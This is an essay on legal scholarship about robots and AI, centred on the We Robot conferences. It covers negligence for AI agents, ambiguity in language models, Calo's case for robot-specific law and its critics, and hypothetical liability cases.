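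The workshop day focused more on hardware. *Catoptromancy*, Grossman's net.wars account, describes a "robot" that Jason Millar and AJung Moon made out of six participants, one acting as the brain and five as sensors. It struggled to find a purple shirt because the human sensors could report only what was within reach of their fingertips. Moon also described a student's robot that kept missing a croissant by 30 centimetres. Its sensor was so slow that the robot was acting on old information, and making it pause fixed the problem. Grossman came away thinking that the technology underlying robots was advancing more slowly than people assume.

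Suzie Dunn and Szilagyi gave participants two scenarios and asked what in them called for a new legal approach. In one, an autonomous vehicle kills a cyclist. In the other, an automated visa system refuses entry to a refugee whose home country has recorded her as a criminal because facial recognition software identified her in pictures of an illegal LGBTQ protest. The refugee may suffer as badly as the cyclist, even though the visa system has no physical contact with her.

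### Negligence and AI agents in Berlin, 2026

In April 2026 We Robot moved to Berlin, where the Robotics and AI Law Society hosted it. The workshop programme listed "agentic AI", meaning software that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction, among the conference's themes (We Robot, 2026).

Veronica Paternolli and Calo presented a case for applying negligence law to such agents. Their paper was titled "Protocols as Custom" in We Robot's March programme, but "Shadows Work & Protocols: A Contingent Case for Negligence in Agentic AI" in the final programme (We Robot, 2026).

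The earlier title refers to an old question in negligence law. Courts often treat what others in the same trade do as evidence of whether a defendant took reasonable care, but custom does not settle the matter. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 American case, two tugs lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided if they had received weather reports by radio. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owners of these tugs liable because a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

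AI agents are too new to have many established customs, but developers have begun to share protocols, the technical rules for how an agent connects to tools, data and other agents. If courts treated these protocols as custom, a developer who ignored them would find it harder to claim reasonable care. An injured person could point to the departure from common practice without reconstructing why the agent did what it did. The companies that write the protocols would also gain considerable influence over the standard of care, although a protocol written to make programs work together may have little to do with safety. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a court can find the custom itself inadequate. The word "contingent" in the final title suggests that Paternolli and Calo's argument depends on certain conditions.

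Agents make the problem Karnow raised in 2013 harder, because both the user and the developer may truthfully say they did not expect the harmful act. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper from outside the conference, proposes sorting cases by how the person and the agent worked together. If the person used the agent purely as a tool, the ordinary rules on defective products and warnings apply. If the two planned the task together, it applies the test for independent contractors, which depends on how much control the hirer keeps. A separate category, "autonomous drift", covers agents that go off course on their own.

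Two other Berlin papers dealt with responsibility for AI more generally. Gleb Papyshev and colleagues proposed "AI risk bonds" as a market mechanism for liability, and the Serbian jurist Janko Munjić proposed a new test of intention for "posthuman agents".

### Language models and ambiguous words

Shira Gur-Arieh's paper also changed its name that spring, from "Ambiguity Collapse & LLMs" to "LLMs and the Collapse of Legal Indeterminacy". *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) explains the underlying idea. Ambiguity collapse happens when a language model settles on one interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the argument people would normally have about it. The definition covers words with several distinct meanings, such as "harmful", which may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and vague words such as "tall", which has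 one meaning but no exact height at which it starts to apply.

In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district had to comply with a law against library books that depict "sex acts". It used ChatGPT to screen the catalogue instead of reviewing each book by hand. Librarians, parents and courts could reasonably disagree about whether a veiled reference in a novel counts as a depiction, but using a model's list of titles settles the question without that debate. Some judges have likewise consulted language models about the "ordinary meaning" of legal terms.

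People settle ambiguous words all the time, and courts must do so to decide cases. Gur-Arieh and colleagues respond that a court gives reasons under its own name, and that the losing side can appeal. A model's reading usually comes without such procedures. It also spreads further, because models are cheap and always available, and people are more likely to treat its polished prose as the final answer than as one opinion to weigh. The power to settle what a word means then passes from publicly accountable officials to the companies that train and deploy the model. Different models already apply incompatible definitions of "hate speech", so whether a post stays online can depend on which model the platform uses.

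Kolt found in 2021 that GPT-3's answers changed with the wording of the question, which adds to the concern. Someone who asks only once sees one confident answer and can't tell that a different wording might have produced another.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to pick a meaning to be useful. They classify the possible harms and give examples, but they don't measure how often those harms occur. They suggest designing systems that show users the competing interpretations, which would help a judge more than a school district that used ChatGPT to avoid reading the books.

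David Atkinson and Paul Ohm's "Revealing AI's Latent Rulebook" was on the AI safety and assurance panel with Paternolli and Calo's paper. "Latent" suggests unwritten rules that a model follows in practice. Such rules would matter to a lawyer or an auditor because they may differ from the developer's published policy. Leah Davis and colleagues contributed a review of system integration audits to the panel.

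### Robots in Berlin

Five of the fifteen Berlin papers had robots in their titles. Irmak Erdogan mapped the AI Act's risk categories onto robots for public safety, "from limited risk to prohibited use". The purpose-based rules that Boine and Rolnick criticised seem to suit these machines. Under the Act, a patrol robot that only answers visitors' questions has to do little more than make clear that it is a machine. The Act prohibits the police from using the same robot to identify faces in public in real time, with narrow exceptions. The hardware may be identical, so a regulator has to look at the use. A robot that runs on a general-purpose model would again be hard to classify by purpose.

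Isaac Sheidlower and colleagues compared public, corporate and private ownership of robots, a choice much like the one Grossman's table had faced with its delivery drones in Boston. Jacopo Ciani and colleagues wanted to move from environmental ethics for robots to an "environmental rule of law". They shared a panel with Ryota Akasaka, who wrote on the right to repair. Questions about who repairs a worn-out machine and who disposes of it arise because robots are physical objects. Tomomi Ota and Rikiya Yamamoto proposed three new laws of robotics based on experience with robots in the field. The workshop also included a visit to a robot laboratory.

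### Calls for papers and a count of titles

We Robot's call for its Berlin meeting described a conference on "law and policy relating to robotics" and invited papers on "robotics and artificial intelligence", the same phrase the 2023 call had used for its topics. The call for the next meeting, at Oxford in April 2027, describes a platform for discussing "current and future robotics and AI policy". This appears to be a sentence reused from We Robot's Berlin event page, which promised discussion of "current and future AI and robotics policy", with robotics moved first. The wording therefore doesn't seem to signal a broader remit.

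The 2025 call addressed people at the forefront of "robot theory, design, or development". The Institute for Ethics in AI's *We Robot 2027* page changes this to "robot and AI theory, design, or development", though the next two lines of the list still mention only robots. The Oxford organisers also ask authors to declare whether and how they used AI in their submissions. They warn that they may run papers through AI detection but will not treat the results as decisive.

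Paper titles give a rough measure of how the programme changed. The count below, from the conference's published programmes, covers every paper in the main sessions, whether presented alone or on a panel. It excludes posters, demonstrations, workshops and special events. A title counts if it names a robot, a vehicle or a weapon, or uses the word "robotics" or "robotic".

| Year | Papers | Titles that count | Share |
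|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 11 | 10 | 91% |
| 2019 | 16 | 7 | 44% |
| 2021 | 14 | 7 | 50% |
| 2023 | 11 | 5 | 45% |
| 2025 | 14 | 3 | 21% |
| 2026 | 15 | 5 | 33% |

Two titles are borderline. Without Asaro's paper on "RoboCop", the 2016 figure is 9 of 11, and without a paper on driver assistance systems, the 2021 figure is 6 of 14. The result for 2026 is the same with either the March or the final programme.

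The share of papers with "robot" in the title fell most between 2016 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. It then stayed close to half until 2023 and was lower at the two most recent meetings. But the numbers are so small that two more such titles in Berlin would have raised the 2026 share to 47 percent, slightly above that of 2023. The papers are also not a random sample, because a committee chooses them each year and the host often changes. The count omits the first four meetings, and 2016 may have been unusually focused on physical robots. The organisers had already invited papers on automated trading agents in 2014.

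Titles can also misrepresent what papers are about. The 2019 count includes Mizrahi's paper on "robotic faux-riginality", which is about copyright in machine-made works. It excludes Abby Everett Jaques's "Why the Moral Machine is a Monster", although the Moral Machine is an online experiment in which people choose whom a self-driving car should kill. Two of the five titles from 2023 mention both robotics and AI, including that of Woodrow Hartzog and Mark McKenna's paper on scale. The count also excludes demonstrations and workshops, where participants were most likely to encounter a physical robot.

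## Whether the law needs rules made for robots

By 2015 dozens of American states had laws about drones or driverless cars. Lawyers disagreed about whether robots as a class need their own rules, doctrines or agency, or whether general law is enough. Anyone who wants law for robots has to say what a robot is, and Neil Richards and Bill Smart began with that question in their paper for the first We Robot in 2012.

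Their definition of a robot, quoted in a Jotwell review, is a constructed system that displays "both physical and mental agency" but is not biologically alive. A machine only has to appear to have this agency to someone watching it, whether or not it has anything like a mind. A chatbot does not qualify because it shows no physical agency.

Lawyers often deal with a new technology by asking what it resembles. A court deciding how far to protect email from police searches might ask whether email is more like a postcard or a sealed letter. In *How Should the Law Think About Robots?*, Richards and Smart (2016) warn that it is tempting to compare a robot to a person. They call this the "Android Fallacy", which includes the belief that a humanoid robot differs in some meaningful way from other robots. According to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *How Should the Law Think About Robots?*, even researchers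 encourage the fallacy by calling cameras "eyes" and describing robots as "scared" of obstacles.

Sousa e Silva (2016), in *Book review*, uses a driverless car to explain the danger. The manufacturer could hide the driving system inside the car or put an android chauffeur at the wheel. The software might be the same in both, but a court that thinks of the android as a driver may treat the manufacturer more leniently. Richards and Smart want the law to treat machines according to what they do, regardless of their shape.

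### Calo's three properties

Ryan Calo's "Robots and the New Cyberlaw," a paper at the 2014 conference, identified three features that make robots distinctive for law, as Robohub reported in *WeRobot2014 conference and the diffusion of robots into society* (2014). The full argument appears in Calo (2015), *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*.

Embodiment matters because the protections American law gave software companies may not extend to robot makers. Early software was unreliable, and courts limited its makers' liability. Under the economic loss doctrine, people generally cannot sue in tort over purely financial losses, so someone whose word processor destroyed a manuscript had no realistic claim. In 1996 Congress added Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post. But a robot can combine software from many authors, including amateurs, with the strength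 to injure someone. The economic loss doctrine does not bar claims for physical injury, and Calo doubted that Congress could easily give robot makers a shield like Section 230.

Calo uses "emergence" to mean useful behaviour that a system's designers did not specify, and prefers it to "autonomy", which suggests that the machine decides or intends something. Emergent behaviour causes the difficulty with foreseeability in tort that Karnow raised in 2013. It causes a similar problem in criminal law, where guilt usually depends on what the defendant intended or knew. In both areas, there may be a victim but nobody who is legally to blame.

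Emergence also weakens a rule that helps injured people who cannot find out what went wrong. In an 1863 English case, a barrel fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. The court let the victim's claim go ahead without direct proof of carelessness, because barrels do not normally fall from warehouses unless someone has been careless. In the United States, a plaintiff who relies on this rule must show that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. If several robots from different companies helped diagnose and treat a patient, perhaps nobody had exclusive control.

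Social valence is people's tendency to react to robots as if they were social beings. One American soldier in Iraq ran fifty metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a damaged robot. Calo expects the law, which mostly divides the world into people and things, to need a category in between. This isn't quite the Android Fallacy, because a rule can take account of how people predictably behave around a machine without assuming that the machine is like them. Kate Darling's case for protecting social robots from abuse, for example, rests partly on what the abuse might do to the abuser and to people who watch.

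None of this would justify special law if small adjustments to existing law were enough. Calo calls a technology legally "exceptional" only if its arrival requires systematic change to law or legal institutions to keep, or if necessary replace, an existing balance of values. Railways are one example, because they helped to make negligence a general measure of liability. For robots, Calo suggested making it a minor criminal offence to put a machine into use that could cause a particular harm, if it then causes that harm. Tort law might rely less on foreseeability and more on keeping risk at a tolerable level, as environmental and financial regulation do.

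### A federal robotics commission

Calo also proposed a new agency, in a report for the Brookings Institution think tank rather than in a conference paper. In *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, Calo (2014) pointed out that new technologies had often led to new agencies. Radio, for instance, led to the Federal Radio Commission in 1927.

The report opens with complaints that Toyota cars were accelerating on their own. The road safety agency found that floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal, but some experts suspected the software. The question was so technical that the Department of Transportation had to borrow engineers from NASA, who cleared the electronics in 2011. Other agencies were separately learning about drones, surgical robots and trading algorithms. A commission could build expertise in one place and lend it to all these agencies, courts and state governments.

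Calo did not want the commission to enforce rules. Reason's *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?* doubted that it would remain advisory, given how other agencies had developed. Robohub's *When it comes to regulating robotics, multiple questions are at issue* (2014) complained that the report ignored existing bodies, including the National Robotics Initiative and two congressional caucuses. Calo also acknowledged that the Internet had no federal agency of its own. The Toyota example gives the proposal only weak support, because the department got its answer by borrowing experts and the suspect part was the computer controlling an ordinary car's throttle.

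### Easterbrook's horse and Doctorow's computer

The best-known objection to this kind of legal field is older than We Robot. In 1996 Frank Easterbrook, a judge and law professor, told attendees at a cyberlaw conference that they might as well study "the law of the horse". He argued that a course collecting all the cases on horse sales, veterinary care and people kicked by horses would be shallow. Students would learn more from general courses on contract, property and tort, which would also prepare them for disputes about horses.

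Lawrence Lessig, a leading cyberlaw scholar, replied in 1999 that studying the Internet did offer a general lesson, because software can control behaviour as effectively as law. For example, a government can make it illegal to copy a song, or a company can sell the song in a file that is nearly impossible to copy. Calo makes a similar claim for robots, arguing that they can leave a victim without a culprit in criminal law, tort and defamation, and that scholars in each field can learn from the others' solutions.

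This is a good argument for a course or a conference but a weaker one for separate legal rules, because the scholars might share what they know and conclude that each field should make its own small change.

The writer Cory Doctorow responded in the Guardian to Calo's paper in the week of the 2014 conference. According to the University of Washington, Doctorow could not think of a legal principle that would be useful for robots but not for computers, or the reverse. In Craphound's *Why I don't believe in robots* (2014), Doctorow wrote that the most important fact about a robot is the software running on it. A robot's owner can replace that software, and its computer is much like any other. Controlling what robots may do by regulating how companies build them would therefore mean regulating computers in general. Governments regulate who may use a scalpel on a patient, but they don't try to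 regulate everything sharp enough to serve as one.

Doctorow (2014), in *Why it is not possible to regulate robots*, did suggest other controls. Regulators could require public reviews of the code, or a kind of driving test for self-driving cars. Insurers could refuse to cover badly designed products, and professional bodies could expel unethical engineers. Calo replied, "I disagreed with Easterbrook then and I disagree with Doctorow now," and repeated that robots have different essential qualities from the Internet.

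The driving test partly supports each of them. It makes sense only because a car can hit someone, so the physical machine affects what the rule should be. But it is a rule for cars and would be useless for a surgical robot. Doctorow can accept rules like this without accepting a law of robots.

### Balkin's reply

Yale law professor Jack Balkin (2015) answered Calo in a law review article, *The Path of Robotics Law*. He praised Calo's account of the problems but rejected the idea that a technology has essential qualities. Thirty years earlier, people might have said that the essential quality of a mobile phone was making calls away from home, but by 2015 the word "phone" already seemed out of date. What matters about a technology depends on how people use it, and they keep finding new uses.

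Balkin then took the three properties in turn. He argued that computers have always had bodies, and a dropped laptop can break someone's toe. A robot differs because its programming lets it respond to its surroundings, but so does the programming of software that trades shares or defames people. Lawyers notice physical injury because judges and Congress have already limited liability for other harms. Emergence doesn't require a body either, and several of Calo's own examples, such as automated trading, had none. Social valence isn't limited to machines that move, because people also respond to machines that speak, as when a man falls in love with an operating system in the film *Her*.

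Balkin replaces social valence with the "substitution effect". People use robots and AI systems in place of humans or animals, but only for certain purposes, and go back to treating them as objects when convenient. He expected legal arguments to be just as opportunistic. A company would claim the rights to a novel its system wrote, but call the system unpredictable when it libeled someone.

The disagreement is partly about the word "essential". Calo already judges whether a technology is exceptional by how it disturbs existing law, and allowed that some virtual systems might count as robots, such as a projected figure that talks to visitors and can order takeaway food on credit. The practical difference is that Calo keeps physical robots at the centre of the field, while Balkin expects the line between robots and other AI to blur and would not base legal rules on it.

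### Failed definitions

Any special rule also needs a definition that courts can apply, and their record in defining robots is not encouraging. Calo studied some sixty years of American cases involving robots. According to Robohub's *American law needs a reboot when it comes to robots* (2016), jurors in one case had to compare two dictionaries. One defined a robot as a device that seems to work with almost human intelligence, and the other as something that works "mechanically and heartlessly".

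Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley, who co-chaired We Robot in 2018, argued in "You Might Be a Robot", a 2020 article in the *Cornell Law Review*, that definitions of robots and AI tend to cover too much, too little, or technology that soon becomes irrelevant, and that better wording would not solve the problem. In their view, California defined social media "bots" so broadly that the term might include people who post with the help of a smartphone. Federal vehicle safety standards were too narrow, because they were written on the assumption that a driver is human.

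Casey and Lemley mainly advised regulating "verbs, not nouns", meaning behaviour instead of things. A case Calo studied shows how this can work. A salvage company found a steamship nearly one and a half miles down, too deep for divers, and sent a robot. Salvage law normally required people to take possession of a wreck in person. The court asked whether the company had located the wreck, could see it live, had a machine beside it that could move objects, and intended to control it. The company met all four conditions and won, without the court having to settle what a robot is.

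Regulating behaviour is harder when a government wants to approve machines before anyone uses them, because the makers must know in advance whether the rule applies. For laws that must single out robots, Casey and Lemley proposed deciding case by case with six functional criteria. That avoids a bad definition but leaves makers less certain whether a law applies to them. Claire Boine and David Rolnick found a related problem in the EU AI Act, whose rules based on a product's purpose did not suit models with many purposes.

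### A delivery robot and a chatbot

Two hypothetical accidents show how much it matters legally whether a machine has a body. In the first, a delivery robot that has learned to save time by cutting between pedestrians knocks one over, breaking her hip.

The pedestrian's injury is physical, so the economic loss doctrine does not bar her claim. The robot is a tangible product, so she can usually sue the manufacturer over a defect without proving carelessness. Emergence is a bigger obstacle. The manufacturer may say that the robot was safe when it was sold, the software supplier that nobody programmed the robot to cut between people, and the delivery company that it couldn't have known the robot would do so. If she asks the court to infer negligence from the accident, she has to show who had exclusive control.

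Social valence matters less here, unless she was hurt pulling the robot out of the path of a bus. American courts have compensated people injured while rescuing other people, but a New York court denied compensation to someone injured while rescuing a cat. A court would probably treat the robot like the cat, even if it is predictable that people will try to save such machines.

In the second accident, a chatbot tells a man that the mushroom he has described is safe to eat. He eats it and his liver fails. Emergence is fully present, since no programmer wrote the answer. Social valence may be stronger than with the delivery robot, because the chatbot answers his doubts in fluent, friendly sentences. Everette, Terp and Postnikoff noted in *From Bot to Robot* (2018) that software bots were already passing as people on social media, which delivery robots were not doing.

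The chatbot lacks only embodiment, and the man's injury is as physical as the broken hip. The difference is that he had to read the advice and act on it. In 1991 a federal appeals court considered the case of readers who ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. It held that the book's contents were not a "product", so strict product liability did not apply. A chatbot's developer will rely on that case. The man can reply that every reader of an encyclopedia gets the same page, while the chatbot wrote an answer for him. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, for defects in the app but not for the ideas it expressed.

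He could also sue for negligence, but he would have to show that the developer should have foreseen this kind of mistake and that someone would rely on it. Section 230 may not help the developer much, because it protects companies from liability for information that somebody else provided.

The lack of a physical injury matters most when the harm is purely financial, but general law can sometimes deal with that too. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia applied the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation and ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline had suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which is the Android Fallacy applied to software rather than a robot. The tribunal rejected this.

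Emergence and social valence thus do not require a body. Embodiment mainly determines which existing protections the victim can use. This fits Balkin's account better than Calo's. If the law treated harmful advice from software as a defective product, much of the difference between the two accidents would disappear. Calo's own work has also moved beyond physical machines. His 2026 paper with Veronica Paternolli applies negligence law to software agents.

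### Scale as another reason for special rules

Woodrow Hartzog and Mark McKenna's paper at the 2023 conference gave a reason for special rules that does not depend on a technology having a physical body. People often object that a technology operates "at scale" without explaining why that should matter legally. Hartzog and McKenna distinguished scale that causes more of a familiar harm from scale that causes a different kind of harm.

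If a faulty update reaches ten thousand delivery robots overnight, many more people may break their hips, but tort law already recognises each injury, and courts can add up the damages. Using facial recognition on a large scale can cause a different kind of harm. A police officer who recognises one person at a protest does little harm, but a camera network that identifies everyone at every protest makes it impossible to attend anonymously. A court that examines each identification separately may find nothing unlawful and overlook that loss of anonymity.

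New rules are easier to justify in the second situation, although it can be hard to tell when a difference in amount has become a difference in kind. The argument also applies beyond robots, since a large database or a social network can change the nature of a harm in the same way, while a single surgical robot in one hospital may not. It therefore supports rules for systems that operate at great scale, whether or not they are robots.

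### Two volumes of *Robot Law*

The conference's founders edited a book of its papers, *Robot Law* (2016), and a second volume followed in 2025, with Kristen Thomasen as an editor alongside Calo and Michael Froomkin. The chapter titles in the two books differ a good deal:

| | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chapters | 14 | 11 |
| Titles containing "robot" or a word formed from it | 12 | 4 |
| Titles mentioning AI or algorithms | 1 | 4 |
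| Chapters on war | 2 | 0 |

The first volume had parts on law enforcement and war, and most of its chapters on responsibility concerned physical machines. The second (Calo, Froomkin and Thomasen, 2025) includes chapters on platform algorithms, medical AI, AI authorship and free speech. Thomasen's chapter on drones is one of the few about a particular physical machine. Although the book is dated 2025, at least six of its eleven chapters grew out of papers discussed at We Robot between 2016 and 2020, and no chapter title mentions language models.

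The first volume's publisher justified the subject by saying that robotics, like the Internet, might require changes in law. The second volume's description covers both robotics and AI and how they disrupt existing legal regimes. Holohan (2025), reviewing the book in *Robot Law*, says that the first volume dealt with foundational issues, while the second concerns systems that are increasingly part of society and can in some respects operate without overt human decisions. Those traits are a reason to study automated systems together, but software that screens job applicants can have them as much as a robot can.

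The editors are not keeping the category to give robots a status of their own. The second volume opens with Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk's chapter "Robot rights? Let's talk about human welfare instead". In *Robot Law II is Now Available! (In Hardback)* (2025), Froomkin recommends the chapter to anyone tempted to give rights to robots or AIs. Froomkin sets aside the possibility of an AI that really seems sentient, and would consider protecting lifelike robots if abusing them made people crueller to animals or each other. Treating AIs as having rights, as the law does with corporations, might also be useful if it served some human purpose. The University of Miami now calls Froomkin's course "AI and Robot Law".
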